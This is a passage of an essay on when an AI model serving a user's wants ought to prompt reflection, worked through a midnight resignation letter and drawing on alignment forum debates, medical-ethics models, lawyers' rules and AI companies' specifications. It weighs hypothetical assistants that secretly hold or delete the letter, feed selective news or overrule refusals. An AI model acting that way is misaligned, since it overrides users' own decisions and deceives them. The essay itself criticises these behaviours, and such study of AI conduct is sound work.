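Still, models keep improving, and a prediction doesn't have to be perfect to be better than a prompt. With the invented scores used earlier for the letter, sending it at once had an expected result of 3, and a prompt that led half of the regretful users to wait had one of 6. Suppose an assistant could tell with 95% accuracy, for both kinds of user, whether they would stand by the letter, and held it whenever it predicted regret. The expected result would be:

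0.9 × (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5) − 0.1 × 0.05 × 60 ≈ 8.0

This is better than the prompt, and 85% accuracy would be about as good as the prompt. If helping users reflect were only a way to find out what they want, a good enough predictor would make it unnecessary.

But the scores leave out how people feel when an assistant quietly holds a letter they told it to send. The 95% accurate assistant would do this to 14% of users. If being overruled lowers each of their results by 15, the expected result falls to about 5.9, and the prompt becomes slightly better again. So it matters a good deal whether users want to make the decision themselves.

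Herd's good employee is quite certain that the boss, deep down, wants a vacation, but still doesn't arrange for someone to cover the boss's work for a month without asking first. The boss would probably dislike having that decision made for them, even if it fulfilled a deep desire. Predicting the boss's desires more accurately wouldn't change this, because the employee is already sure about the vacation.

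However, someone can want to make a decision without wanting to think it through. The boss may be happy to hear "Shall I clear your calendar for August?" and say yes without thinking about it. Many people who book a restaurant don't care about making the decision at all. An assistant could serve users who only want the final say by telling them its prediction: "I think you'll want to stay once you've gotten over today's argument. Should I hold the letter?" This leaves the decision to them and takes them less time than working out the answer alone.

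An open prediction like this also gives the user something to reflect on, since they have to compare it with their own sense of the situation. But it is a risky way to prompt reflection because it supplies a conclusion, which a user who has found the assistant right about most things may simply accept. If the user had no settled want, accepting the prediction could make it true.

Premise 3 therefore holds for many decisions now, but it may hold for fewer as prediction improves. It will still hold where users want to reach conclusions themselves, as many people do about their work, relationships and beliefs.

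### Whether reflection corrects mistakes or adds them

When Dai described reflection as a built-in safety mechanism, a reader posting as cousin_it replied that reflection is "divergent and unsafe" and that low-level instincts are the safety checks. cousin_it gave the example of someone who concludes from a grand theory of society that a whole class of people must die to bring about a golden age, but whose gut feeling is that killing so many people is wrong. If this is right, premise 4 is false, and an assistant that prompts reflection may weaken the user's best protection against a terrible mistake.

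Dai replied that people's gut instincts were trained on a very narrow range of situations and can't be trusted outside it. For example, someone playing a game on a very powerful computer might discover that the game has accidentally evolved a species that seems sentient. Gut feeling offers little help in deciding whether the player may shut the game down, or whether it matters if they save it first, if they never plan to resume it, or if identical creatures live in other copies of the game. Refusing to shut it down isn't a safe default, since it might waste resources that could create more value elsewhere.

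Dai agreed that reflection goes wrong pretty often and saw no remedy except learning to do it better, including with help from AI. Dai later suggested that intuition and deliberate reasoning should act as safety checks for each other.

That last suggestion fits the resignation case better than either of the opposing views. The user in the example may be acting on a gut feeling in wanting to send the letter tonight, and a night's thought would check it. Another user may have dreaded Monday every Sunday evening for two years and each time talked themselves out of leaving with sensible reasons about their pension. For that user, the dread is a check on the reasoning. An assistant that only asked them for reasons would help them make the same mistake again, so a good prompt to reflect has to allow for feelings as well as arguments.

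The pace of reflection matters as well. Harms reports becoming more coherent over the years, smoothly and mostly without pressure, and suspects that being pushed into coherence when younger would have turned out worse. If an assistant asks a user at midnight for a consistent account of their career goals, the user may make one up to satisfy the assistant.

A further danger, which Dai worried about, is that an AI sincerely trying to help could produce moral or philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. It could also in effect search for adversarial examples, which here means inputs that exploit flaws in human values to get a wrong response. A method that rewards whatever people respond to would be enough to cause this. For example, an assistant might learn that a certain question makes users reconsider quitting their jobs, and ask it more and more, whether or not they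 are correcting a mistake.

These exchanges offer examples and counterexamples but don't measure how often reflection helps. They do suggest that premise 4 is more plausible for brief reflection about a particular choice than for far-reaching reflection about how to live. A user who asks whether they are tired of the job or angry about today can check the answer against how they felt last week, and will find out within days if they were wrong. Someone who spends a year rebuilding their values from first principles has fewer checks of this kind, and by the end may no longer trust the feelings that could have warned them of a mistake.

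### When all five premises hold

The argument applies only to requests for which all its premises hold, so it isn't enough for each premise to be true often. If premises 2 to 5 each held for 70% of requests, independently of one another, all four would hold for only about 24% (0.7⁴). They are probably not independent, because a user who voices doubts gives the assistant a reason to suspect a mistake and is also more likely to welcome help. But the calculation shows how an assistant could find every premise plausible in general and still be wrong most of the times it prompts reflection.

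The conclusion is also only about what the assistant tries to do. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, thought it would probably be easy to get a well-motivated AI to realize that it should help people understand their values. Dai agreed that this part seems easy, but thought that helping would be much harder. The five premises support Shah's claim for the cases they cover, but they don't show that the assistant has the skill to help.

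If we assume premise 1, the assistant serves its user's idealized wants. The table below shows the different results that the other premises then give for three requests.

| | Letter at midnight, no known history | Letter at midnight, after three months of planning with the assistant | "What is 10 kilometers in miles?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there reason to suspect a mistake? | Yes: the hour, the stakes and no sign of a plan | Very little | No |
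| Is the user's own thinking needed? | Partly: a fact is enough for the bonus, but not for whether they want to leave | They have already done most of it | No |
| Would reflection help? | Probably, if the user can step back from today's events | Probably not much | No |
| Does the user want it at that cost? | Unclear | Probably not tonight | No |

None of premises 2 to 5 holds for the request for a distance, so the assistant should simply answer that it is about 6.2 miles. The assistant could be wrong about what the user needs, since they might be filling in a form that requires kilometers, but one more fact would correct the mistake.

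After the three months of planning, the assistant should send the letter unless something unusual has happened. If the user had decided last week to resign in June, after the bonus, and now wanted to resign in March, the assistant would have good reason to ask what had changed.

If the assistant doesn't know the user's history, it should mention the bonus first and prompt reflection only if that doesn't settle the matter. Holding the letter while the user thinks may not be safe. Shah expected a well-motivated AI to avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until it understood people's values better. Dai asked how it could recognize such actions before it knew those values, since whether an action can be reversed depends on what people care about. If the user has accepted another job on condition that they resign today, they can't undo the delay. The assistant should therefore ask its question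 at once and say plainly that it has not yet sent the letter.

Premise 5 remains the most doubtful in this case. The user asked the assistant to send the letter immediately, perhaps because they have already thought about it or because they are afraid of changing their mind. The assistant can find out whether they want help by asking, "Do you want to talk this through first, or should I send it now?" If the user says to send it, premise 5 probably fails for tonight, and the assistant has no reason under this argument to ask again.

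## Users who do not want to reflect

If a user declines to talk through a decision, whether the assistant should ask again another day depends on whether the refusal is passing or settled. A passing refusal comes from something temporary, such as tiredness or a deadline, and the user would drop it once that was over. A settled refusal is one the user would keep after thinking about it. Users may say the same words in both cases, so the assistant has to judge from other evidence.

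### Four users with the same letter

One user has until midnight to resign, as a condition of a job offer from another company, and it is 11:50. An assistant serving the narrow want sends the letter. One serving the idealized want also sends it, but first mentions the bonus to the user in a sentence, because that takes seconds to read, while a conversation about motives could lose the user the new job. The next day, the assistant serving the idealized want has a reason to ask about the move while the user can still negotiate with both companies, whereas the one serving the narrow want would wait for the user to mention it.

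A user who is in a hurry for years may have a sensible reason each time they decline to reflect, yet never think about where their decisions are leading. Alex Zhu, who writes about AI alignment as zhukeepa, described this danger on a larger scale in a story about a superintelligent messiah who sincerely tries to help his followers. They would have cared about animal suffering if they had reflected on it, but they blissed themselves out first. An assistant could ask a permanently hurried user, at a quiet moment, whether they would like to review their larger decisions every few months. If they understand the offer and decline it, their refusal is probably settled. A person can decide, after thinking about it, that they want a life with little reflection, and their idealized want is then to be left alone.

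Another user has planned their resignation for three months and knows that they lose their nerve at the last moment. On Sunday they told the assistant to send the letter on Thursday night, whatever they said before then, and not to discuss it. Like Ulysses, they don't want to reflect further because they have already done so. If they say nothing on Thursday, the assistant should send the letter under either reading.

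If they write "Wait, don't send it" at 11:50, the readings conflict. The narrow want is now to hold the letter. To find the idealized want, the assistant has to decide whether the user was thinking better on Sunday or on Thursday, a question the user answered in advance. An assistant that always gave way would make such arrangements useless. But people can also bind themselves in the first hour of a quarrel, and such an instruction only prolongs the anger, so the assistant should consider how the user came to give it. News is another exception. If the company announced on Thursday afternoon that it would pay six months' salary to people who volunteer to leave next quarter, the assistant should mention it, because the user wanted protection only from their own fear.

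Another user wants to send a resignation letter because their movement teaches that members should give up paid work. They are certain of the doctrine and refuse to discuss the letter because they regard doubt as a temptation. Their refusal may be temporary if they joined last weekend, but is probably settled if they joined thirty years ago. An assistant that serves the narrow want sends the letter in either case. On the idealized reading, what the assistant should do depends on which part of the doctrine is mistaken. It can correct a false claim by the movement's founder that the company's pension fund has collapsed, but no fact of that kind can correct the belief that obedience matters more than a career.

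Zhu went further than correcting facts, arguing that religious people implicitly care about logical consistency in everyday life, so their values on reflection would include having true beliefs, and they would become atheists. But Zhu would not generally trust religious people to reach that conclusion by reflecting. An assistant that agreed with Zhu would serve a want that its user denies having and might never discover. A believer could argue just as easily that atheists who love justice implicitly care about God. We can't use the idealized reading to choose between these arguments without first deciding what good reflection is.

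A user's certainty may also be partly for show. Dai worried that if people become able to lock in their values permanently, many will do so to signal faith or loyalty. Someone who refuses to reflect for that reason might welcome a question asked in private.

The last user, an example from Dai, tells the assistant to block every message that might change their views. Dai had in mind people who want only to maximize, say, the glory of their god or humanity's level of technology. Since they don't think they need further moral development, they can have their AI block anything that might change their values. People who are still unsure about morality need to hear new arguments, so they can't do this and are easier to manipulate. Dai even admitted to possibly being willing to manipulate the values of people with such fixed goals, especially if they were trying to manipulate Dai's. That would be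 self-defense, and it would not justify manipulation by an assistant that works for them.

A user who asks for such a filter for two weeks after a death in the family is refusing to reflect only temporarily, and the assistant can simply apply it. A permanent filter is harder. Even an assistant that serves only the narrow want has to decide which messages the filter covers, since a note about the bonus might change the user's views, and so might the assistant's own replies. It also has to ask whether the filter covers plain factual errors.

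On the idealized reading, the filter is a problem because it removes the evidence that might have led the user to turn it off. After five years the user may be content, but this is weak evidence that they should keep the filter, because they have heard nothing that could disturb their contentment. The assistant could suggest keeping the blocked messages in a folder and reminding the user once a year that it exists. If the user understands what they are giving up and rejects even that, the assistant can no longer appeal to a mild idealization. It could justify letting messages through only by claiming to know what the user would want after a much larger change of mind.

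### Shah's condition and Dai's replies

Rohin Shah thinks that in these cases, help with reflection depends on whether people want it. He and Dai were discussing metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical reasoning works, which Dai thinks people must understand much better to answer hard questions about values. Shah thought a well-motivated AI would be fine if its operators agreed that these questions need solving. It would defer to them and do what they asked, which might include raising arguments they hadn't considered. He assumed that people who no longer had to worry about food or disease could make progress given enough time.

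If the operators don't agree, Shah was "very pessimistic" that the AI would help anyway. An AI that learns its goals from people who see no need to solve these questions will probably learn that there is none. The only alternative he could imagine was to program in the right goals without any learning, which he considered hopeless. So he saw the problem as one of social coordination, and supported efforts to persuade people, such as more public writing about what humanity should do after AGI.

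If Shah is right, intent-aligned assistants will mostly help users reflect when they already want to, and won't make other users want to. An assistant would patiently help a user who is curious about their own motives explore them, but it would give the user with the permanent filter a good filter.

Shah also appealed to what an operator would want on reflection. If a technical fix agrees with those wishes, he argued, a well-motivated AI would already do what the fix requires. If the fix goes against them, it is unclear where the AI would learn what to do instead, or why anyone would use it. This argument fits awkwardly with his pessimism, because an operator who sees no need for philosophy today might see one after a year's thought, and an AI that aimed at their wishes on reflection would then have a reason to help. His pessimism is best understood as a prediction that an AI which learns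 from such people would never find out that reflection could change their minds.

One of Dai's several replies was that coordination is really hard. If people could be relied on to coordinate, Dai asked, why couldn't they simply delay AI until they knew how to give it good motives? Shah answered that delaying AI means interfering with something already under way, whereas there are no established norms yet for how to use AI. Dai then asked whether that would have been a good argument before AI development began, when the public could have been cautious about AI itself.

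Dai also proposed two technical approaches. One was to make AI at least as helpful with philosophical questions as with technical ones, so that a user could ask, "Am I likely to be corrupted by access to this technology?" This would help only users who ask. The other was to solve metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether any are true, and build the solution into the AI. The AI could then work out a user's actual values and restore them even after the user had been corrupted. This would reach people who refuse to reflect, but the AI would have to act against what they say they want.

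Dai thought that even asking a user about a plan could do harm. Dai compared a person to a badly designed AI that has been tested successfully on only a narrow range of inputs. A much more powerful AI that asked this person about arbitrary plans might damage their judgment, so it would need to break each plan into smaller questions that they could safely handle. Shah preferred to gradually expand what the AI does, so that people have time to work out what they want.

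Dai and Shah returned to the subject in the comments on Dai's post *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, which lists ways in which humanity might get hard philosophical questions right. Shah was most optimistic about the last of these, in which AIs obey their users and enough of those users care about philosophy. Dai pointed out that competing companies will have to give customers what they ask for, so ordinary users would need to care as well. Otherwise all the companies would have to agree to be paternalistic and keep certain choices and technologies from their customers. Dai added that if AIs obeyed their overseers or the companies instead of customers, that much power would tend to corrupt whoever held it. Shah replied that customers' AIs would obey the customers, but he hoped most of the power would stay with the people overseeing AI.

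### Whether people with vast power would choose to reflect

Zhu considered how people would use such power by imagining a button that makes one person a million billion times more powerful, through some combination of faster thought, greater intelligence and more resources. Zhu guessed that fewer than 100 people alive, and possibly none, would then have a better than even chance of avoiding an irreversible catastrophe. Zhu held these views only weakly.

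Zhu mainly feared what the post calls an "epistemic pit", a badly wrong conclusion that someone takes an enormous or infinite time to abandon. A person with decisive power has much less reason to consider other people's perspectives. Zhu thought that if a religious leader gained this power, the whole world would more likely than not stay religious forever. One reader suggested that it might matter whether the person first heard a five-minute lecture on the danger of locking in their values. Zhu doubted it, and expected most people who tried to discover what they would think on reflection to get stuck without noticing.

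Paul Christiano could see why many people might fail through haste, but not why nearly everyone would. He argued that people could use their power to preserve whatever they think is good about how humanity deliberates now, such as competition between ideas or the arrival of new generations. He thought that more than 10% of people would support and act on a view like this, and that more than 1% would let the world's deliberation continue on its present course. One percent of today's population is more than 80 million people, compared with Zhu's 100.

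Part of this gap comes from different standards. Christiano was counting people who would leave humanity's deliberation at least as healthy as it is today. Zhu was pessimistic about humanity's current course, so someone who merely continued it might still fail Zhu's test. They also disagreed about how easily people get stuck, and neither had evidence to settle this, since nobody has ever had such power.

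It is also hard to tell who is stuck in an epistemic pit. A reader said that people in 1600 would have dismissed anyone who argued against slavery, and asked how someone inside a pit could recognize it. Zhu hoped that a better understanding of philosophical reasoning would make this possible. Zhu also suggested that nearly all of humanity has always been in a pit because it lacks Buddhist enlightenment. Many people would reject that example, so they would also disagree with Zhu about who can be trusted.

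*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* revived the dispute in spring 2026. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, which here means what one person would want after full reflection. The post argues that dictators do many terrible things to stay in power, and that most people freed from that need would eventually choose a flourishing world. In the comments, a critic gave the example of religious zealots who want there to be people burning in hell. The author answered that keeping such a belief while knowing everything would take a very strong commitment. The critic replied that a zealot might stop believing in God and still think a just world needs people suffering in hell.

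The essay *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) gives two reasons to doubt that reflection would make a world run by one person turn out well. People who start with similar views may end up far apart, just as two people who leave the same spot will still be close after each walks 10 meters, but may not be after 100 miles. People may also have no interest in acting on the conclusions they reach through open-ended reflection. Someone who wants to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, has a reason to investigate what that is. But Alice, an example in the essay, might instead be devoted to one cause that she happens to believe is best, and wouldn't change course if she learned otherwise, so reflection on what is best would offer her nothing. The user who is certain of a doctrine may be in the same position.

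Power matters here because it removes pressures that make people reconsider even when they don't want to. If an assistant accepts an ordinary user's refusal to discuss their resignation, the user still has many other chances to discover a mistake, through friends, bills and a new manager. A user with absolute power, or with a permanent filter, has far fewer such chances.

### Four tests for where serving ends

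Paternalism means overriding a person's choice, or getting around it, for their own good. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI that supports human flourishing, raises but does not answer the questions of when an AI may resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of their longer-term flourishing, and when doing so unjustifiably restricts their liberty. Several tests are possible for when help with reflection stops being a service to the user, but each gets some cases wrong.

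**Would the user thank the assistant in hindsight?** This test would excuse an assistant whose one unwelcome question saved the user from a decision they would have hated. But an assistant can also manufacture the user's later approval. Suppose it secretly deletes the letter, then spends a year praising the user's job and passing on only good news about the company. When the user finds out, they may be sincerely grateful. A reader of Zhu's post gave the extreme example of someone who turned themselves into a being that cares only about making paperclips and wouldn't regret it, because the change led to more paperclips.

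Asking a version of the user whom nobody influenced doesn't solve this. The same reader imagined tiny robots in someone's brain that are slowly making them care only about paperclips. The person removes the robots and is glad, but the version of them who would have kept the robots would call this a mistake. Users can also condemn good help in hindsight. Suppose a user hears about the bonus and waits two weeks to collect it, but the company goes bankrupt first and they lose everything. They may blame the assistant for telling them.

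**Is the help open?** An assistant passes this test if it tells the user what it is doing and why, so secretly deleting the letter fails. But an assistant that announces, "I think you should stay, and I'll bring it up every hour until you agree," would pass even though it is steering the user. Help that the user asked for can also fail the test. Suppose a user asks the assistant in March to delay their angry emails by an hour without telling them, because they would switch off any delay they noticed. When the assistant delays an email in June, it fails because it hides what it is doing. A better version of the test would require the assistant to be open about the arrangement, but not about each use of it.

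**Could the user have reached another answer?** An assistant that asks every hour until the user agrees fails this test, because it accepts only one answer. But good help can also appear to fail, because it sometimes leads nearly everyone to the same answer. If an assistant tells 100 users that resigning today would lose them a large bonus, 99 might decide to wait. Steering can also pass the test if many users don't go along with it. An assistant that uses flattery to keep users in their jobs might persuade only 60 out of 100, so each of the 100 could have resisted.

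It may be better to ask whether the user's answer would have changed if their reasons had been different. A user with no bonus to lose would ignore a warning about losing it, whereas flattery may work just as well on someone with excellent reasons to leave. This test handles both examples, but it can't be used to choose between two honest questions that would lead the same undecided user to opposite decisions.

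On this test, help serves users only if they would count it as better thinking by their own standards. *Positive Alignment* lists others who might claim to set the standard, including communities, AI companies and democratic institutions. *Full-Stack Alignment* mentions an ambitious approach in which an AI helps users develop their moral views toward greater "robustness and clarity". Some users would welcome that, but the user who considers doubt a temptation would not.

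People seem able to judge the values an adviser reasons from separately from its conclusion. Participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) favored an AI adviser that reasoned from their preferred values, even when its recommendation came from different ones. This preference weakened when they considered the same advisers for tasks that would give the AI more autonomy, and more of them chose no adviser at all. A user may therefore accept an assistant's reasoning about the resignation letter without wanting the assistant to decide whether to send it.

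The user's own standard is the best of these candidates, but it too can give the wrong answer. Suppose a user returns from a three-month retreat with a charismatic teacher, during which they had no contact with anyone else, and now judges every question by what the teacher would approve of. By that standard, a good assistant would report messages from the user's worried sister to the teacher. Few people would call this helping the user think, since the teacher supplied the standard while the user was isolated. The assistant could appeal to the standards the user held before the retreat, but a user who had honestly changed their mind would object.

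The philosopher Will MacAskill favors AI systems that help users reflect on their values and consider the consequences for others, without promoting a particular moral view, according to the summary of an interview with the podcast host Wiblin. This would rule out an assistant that tried to convert users to or from a doctrine. But asking users to consider the consequences for others already applies a standard that some users will reject.

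### The case for respecting a refusal

*SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from a written specification, includes a sample principle that would settle many of these cases: if a request carries risks the user may not have considered, the assistant should make them clear and then respect the user's choice. One reason given is that users live with the consequences of decisions about their own lives. Another is that withholding help on the assumption that someone can't handle it is disrespectful and usually mistaken.

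What a refusal tells the assistant depends on who tends to refuse. Suppose, as before, that there is a 0.9 chance that the user would stand by the letter. If 80% of users who would stand by it refuse to talk, and only 40% of those who would regret it do, a refusal raises the chance to about 0.95 (0.72 ÷ 0.76). If angry people are the ones who refuse, and the percentages are reversed, a refusal lowers the chance to about 0.82 (0.36 ÷ 0.44). With the invented scores used earlier, sending the letter is better than holding it whenever the chance is above 0.8. So a refusal needn't justify overruling the user, even when it makes regret somewhat more likely.

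An assistant without some respect for refusals could also treat each one as a sign that the user needs more reflection. The user could then stop the prompting only by agreeing to reflect. People would soon stop telling such an assistant about their decisions, and it could no longer mention the bonus. An assistant can warn too often as well as too rarely, and doctors and lawyers have professional rules to manage this problem.

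Deferring to users becomes harder to justify as AI becomes more competent than they are. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* points out that an AI that accepts correction from humans will often accept it from people who are wrong about very important matters. But a user's claim to make decisions about their own life never depended on being the best judge. Most people would want the final say on whether to resign from their job, even if they knew that an adviser had a better record than they did.

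The principle in *SIGMA* covers only matters that are legitimately the user's to decide. Whether to send a resignation letter is usually the user's decision. A ruler who refuses to reconsider a plan for the whole world is deciding for billions of other people, who may have good reasons to want an AI that resists. But intent alignment with the ruler would give the AI no reason to protect those people from the ruler.

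## Rules for advisers: doctors, lawyers and AI assistants

Doctors and lawyers have long had to decide how far to question what their patients and clients ask for, and AI companies now write rules on this for their models. Doctors who follow requests without question may act on a wish that a frightened patient will give up by the next day, but if they question every request, they take over decisions that belong to the patient. The main dispute is whether advisers should only help people find out what they value or should also argue about what is worth valuing.

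### Four kinds of doctor

*Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship*, a 1992 paper by two American physicians, Emanuel and Emanuel, described four ideals of how a doctor should help a patient decide. The paper became influential, and its scheme appears in the Council of Europe's *IV. Theoretical framework of the doctor-patient relationship*.

- An informative doctor assumes that patients know what they value and lack only facts. The doctor supplies the facts, makes no recommendation and carries out whatever the patient chooses.
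- An interpretive doctor assumes that patients' values are often half-formed or in conflict. The doctor gives the facts, helps patients find out what matters to them and suggests the treatment that fits, without judging whether their values are good ones.
- A deliberative doctor also argues about what is worth valuing. The doctor tells patients which health-related values seem most admirable and tries to persuade them, but leaves the decision to them.
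- A paternalistic doctor works out what is best and presents selected information that will encourage the patient to agree. The doctor expects the patient to be thankful eventually, even if they would object now.

All four models leave some room for the patient's autonomy but define it differently. The informative doctor takes it to mean control over treatment, the interpretive doctor self-understanding, and the deliberative doctor moral self-development. The paternalistic doctor asks only that the patient assent, at the time or later. So someone who wants doctors to respect autonomy still has to choose among the models.

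The Emanuels applied the models to the case of a 43-year-old woman with a 3.5-centimeter breast tumor that has not spread to her lymph nodes. She has recently divorced and gone back to work as a legal aide. The informative doctor tells her that about 80% of patients survive ten years, whether they have the whole breast removed or have only the lump removed and then get radiation. The doctor adds that studies disagree about chemotherapy for cases like hers, and that she could join a trial.

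The interpretive doctor gives her much of the same information and then talks with her about her life. This doctor suggests that she wants to fight the cancer but also needs a healthy self-image and time outside the hospital, which favors radiation without chemotherapy. The doctor then asks, "Do I understand you?" The deliberative doctor recommends radiation and a chemotherapy trial, partly because she would get excellent care in the trial and partly to help women who get the disease later. The paternalistic doctor has already asked the radiation therapist to see her, and tells her that a few months of hardship from chemotherapy are worth the possible extra years. The medical facts are the same throughout, so the advice on chemotherapy differs because of whose values each doctor relies on.

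Assistants modeled on these doctors would also handle the midnight resignation letter differently from one another. An informative assistant would mention the bonus and then do as the user decided. An interpretive one would ask whether the user wants to leave the job or get away from something that happened today, then say how it understood the answer so the user could correct it. A deliberative one might go on to argue that leaving on good terms is worth two more weeks of discomfort. A paternalistic one would describe the dangers of resigning and leave out the reasons to go, hoping the user would be grateful later.

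### The case for the deliberative doctor

The Emanuels rejected the informative model as a general ideal because people are often unsure what they want. They relied on the idea that people have second-order desires, which Frankfurt had made central to being a person. A patient who can revise their desires needs more than a list of options. American law had nevertheless moved toward the informative model, especially after *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) emphasized a doctor's duty to give patients the facts they need to choose. Reformers who called for "shared decision making" usually meant that doctors should supply the facts and patients the values, which the Emanuels considered the informative model under a new name.

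They preferred the deliberative model, mainly because of how they understood autonomy. On their view, people are autonomous only if they examine their values critically, decide whether those values are desirable and act on the ones they affirm. Talking with a doctor who knows them can be part of that process.

The Emanuels also appealed to what people already expect of doctors. Most people admire a doctor who makes a recommendation and argues for it. They want doctors to urge smokers to quit and patients with HIV to practice safer sex, which protects other people. Patients also choose doctors partly for their values, as when a pregnant woman picks an obstetrician who orders few prenatal tests. The Emanuels conceded that many doctors lack the skill for such conversations, but blamed this partly on the informative model. They wanted medical schools to teach the skill and insurers to pay for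 the time these conversations take.

The main objection is that doctors have no special knowledge of how health ranks against other things people care about. In a society with conflicting values, the advice a patient got would depend on which doctor they saw. Patients also go to doctors for treatment and may not want to revise their values. The Emanuels replied that a deliberative doctor, like a good teacher, persuades without imposing anything. That answers the charge of coercion, but it doesn't show that doctors know how to rank health against other values.

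Their argument from autonomy also supports less than they concluded. If people need to examine their values critically, a doctor can help by asking hard questions and pointing out conflicts. The patient can then judge the values without the doctor having to say which are most admirable.

Interpretive doctors can have this problem too. The Emanuels warned that those with little time or talent for interpretation may impose their own values while claiming to describe the patient's, and that a patient overwhelmed by illness may accept the description. An AI assistant runs the same risk when it tells an exhausted user, "It sounds as though you really want to stay."

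### From the clinic to the assistant

The deliberative model depends on two features of medicine that AI assistants lack. First, the doctor discusses only values that bear on the patient's disease and treatment. A general assistant has no such boundary, because the same user may ask it about a job, a marriage and a vote. Second, patients can find another doctor with different values. An AI company gives one set of values to a model that can interact with hundreds of millions of people, as OpenAI's does. If the model argued for its values as a deliberative doctor does, the main worry would be that a great many people would hear the same arguments, rather than that advice varies between advisers.

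The Emanuels thought doctors should use different models in different situations. In an emergency, when waiting for consent might cause irreversible harm, they accepted paternalism. They thought the interpretive model was probably right for patients with clear but conflicting values, such as a 65-year-old woman with leukemia. She had decided against more chemotherapy if the disease came back, but it returned a few months before the birth of her first grandchild, and she was torn about whether to endure the treatment to see the child. They thought the informative model might be justified in a walk-in clinic, where doctor and patient meet once.

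An assistant that knows nothing of the user's history is like the walk-in doctor. It can mention the bonus but has little basis for describing what the user cares about. An assistant that has helped for three months could give that description, though by then the user may not need it. The exception for emergencies does not permit an assistant to hold the letter, because it covers cases in which there is no time to consult the patient, and the assistant can consult the user who is writing to it at midnight.

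### What American lawyers owe their clients

The Emanuels thought the deliberative model also suited lawyers, at least in some respects. The American Bar Association asks less of lawyers in its *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, which U.S. states adapt into binding rules.

Under Rule 1.2, the client sets the objectives of the representation, and the lawyer must consult the client about the means. The client decides whether to settle a lawsuit. In a criminal case, the client also decides how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify. Rule 1.4 requires the lawyer to explain as much as the client reasonably needs to make informed decisions. Rule 2.1 requires independent judgment and candid advice. It also permits, but does not require, the lawyer to raise moral, economic, social and political considerations that may be relevant to the client's situation.

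Under the Association's comments on Rule 2.1, lawyers generally don't have to give advice until a client asks, but they may have to speak up if they know the client is planning something likely to have serious legal consequences for the client. They ordinarily have no duty to look into a client's affairs uninvited or to give advice the client has said is unwanted, though they may offer advice that seems to be in the client's interest. A lawyer may take a request for purely technical advice at face value if the client has experience of legal matters, but may need to point out to an inexperienced client that more is at stake than the law.

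Suppose the user at midnight sends the resignation letter to an employment lawyer and asks the lawyer to deliver it. If the lawyer has read the contract, they almost certainly have a duty to explain that resigning before the end of the month means losing the bonus, because that is a legal consequence. The lawyer may also ask whether the client really wants to leave the job, but doesn't have to. If the client answers, "I don't want to discuss it," the lawyer doesn't have to raise the subject again and should deliver the letter.

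The Association has a separate rule for clients with diminished capacity to make decisions. A lawyer may take protective action if such a client risks substantial harm and cannot adequately act in their own interest. Being angry about work doesn't count as diminished capacity. Lawyers who fundamentally disagree with what a client insists on doing may also withdraw from the case, but they can't replace the client's aim with their own.

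These rules fit the finding that mild idealization gives stronger support for giving people facts than for making them reflect. Under them, a lawyer may raise a matter once with a client who refuses to reflect, but need not persist.

### Anthropic's constitution

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to attend to the user's underlying goals and unstated standards. Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview and care about their long-term well-being.

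Anthropic expects these aims to conflict and gives some guidance for when they do. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally err on the side of their autonomy. Anthropic is also wary of technology that serves people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests. It accepts that users will rely on Claude, but asks whether, on reflection, they would endorse that reliance. For example, someone who asks for code may want only the code, or may be trying to learn to program.

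Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter users or try to maximize how much they use it. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about them is. By default, it should volunteer relevant information unless something outweighs this, such as the information not being useful enough. But Anthropic also lists lecturing or moralizing when no one asked as a fault of overcautious assistants. As a test for manipulation, Anthropic suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

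On the resignation letter, these instructions clearly favor mentioning the bonus. They also allow Claude to ask about today's events, because Anthropic asks Claude to look for underlying goals and to care about how the user's life goes. They don't cover how much weight to give the hour or the user's mood, so Claude has to judge whether asking would be caring or intrusive. If the user still wants to resign after hearing Claude's concerns, the decision is the user's and Claude should send the letter.

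Anthropic hopes that Claude will help people be smarter and saner by their own lights. This makes Claude more like the interpretive doctor than the deliberative one, since the user's standards determine what counts as an improvement. But concern for the user's long-term well-being could lead Claude to favor something the user doesn't currently care about. The constitution doesn't reduce that concern to serving wants, so an assistant that followed the constitution might prompt reflection for reasons beyond intent alignment.

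### OpenAI's Model Spec

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec to clarify, among other things, how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). A larger revision followed on October 29, which OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version's five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

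One passage in the October version covers almost exactly the case of the resignation letter. The blogger thezvi quotes it at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI rejects a model that only follows instructions literally or seeks immediate approval, because it will fail in situations its users did not foresee. It also rejects a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, because it would replace the user's judgment with its own. OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully.

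OpenAI gives the example of a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. As part of understanding what the user wants, the model can raise this when appropriate and help the user reflect, but it must not act as though the user had already made the decision it predicts. An assistant that is 95% sure the user will regret sending a letter may share that prediction and ask, but it may not quietly hold the letter back.

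According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), when the model helps someone compare job offers, it can rely on a priority they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states this assumption and lets them correct it. An assistant that remembered the user's interest in predictable hours could likewise mention it before sending the resignation letter, and say that the priority might have changed.

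Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has told the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a chocolate cake, the model asks whether they want to make an exception and orders the cake if they confirm. If the user asks for cupcakes for their child's class, the model orders them without asking, because the rule was about the user's own impulses.

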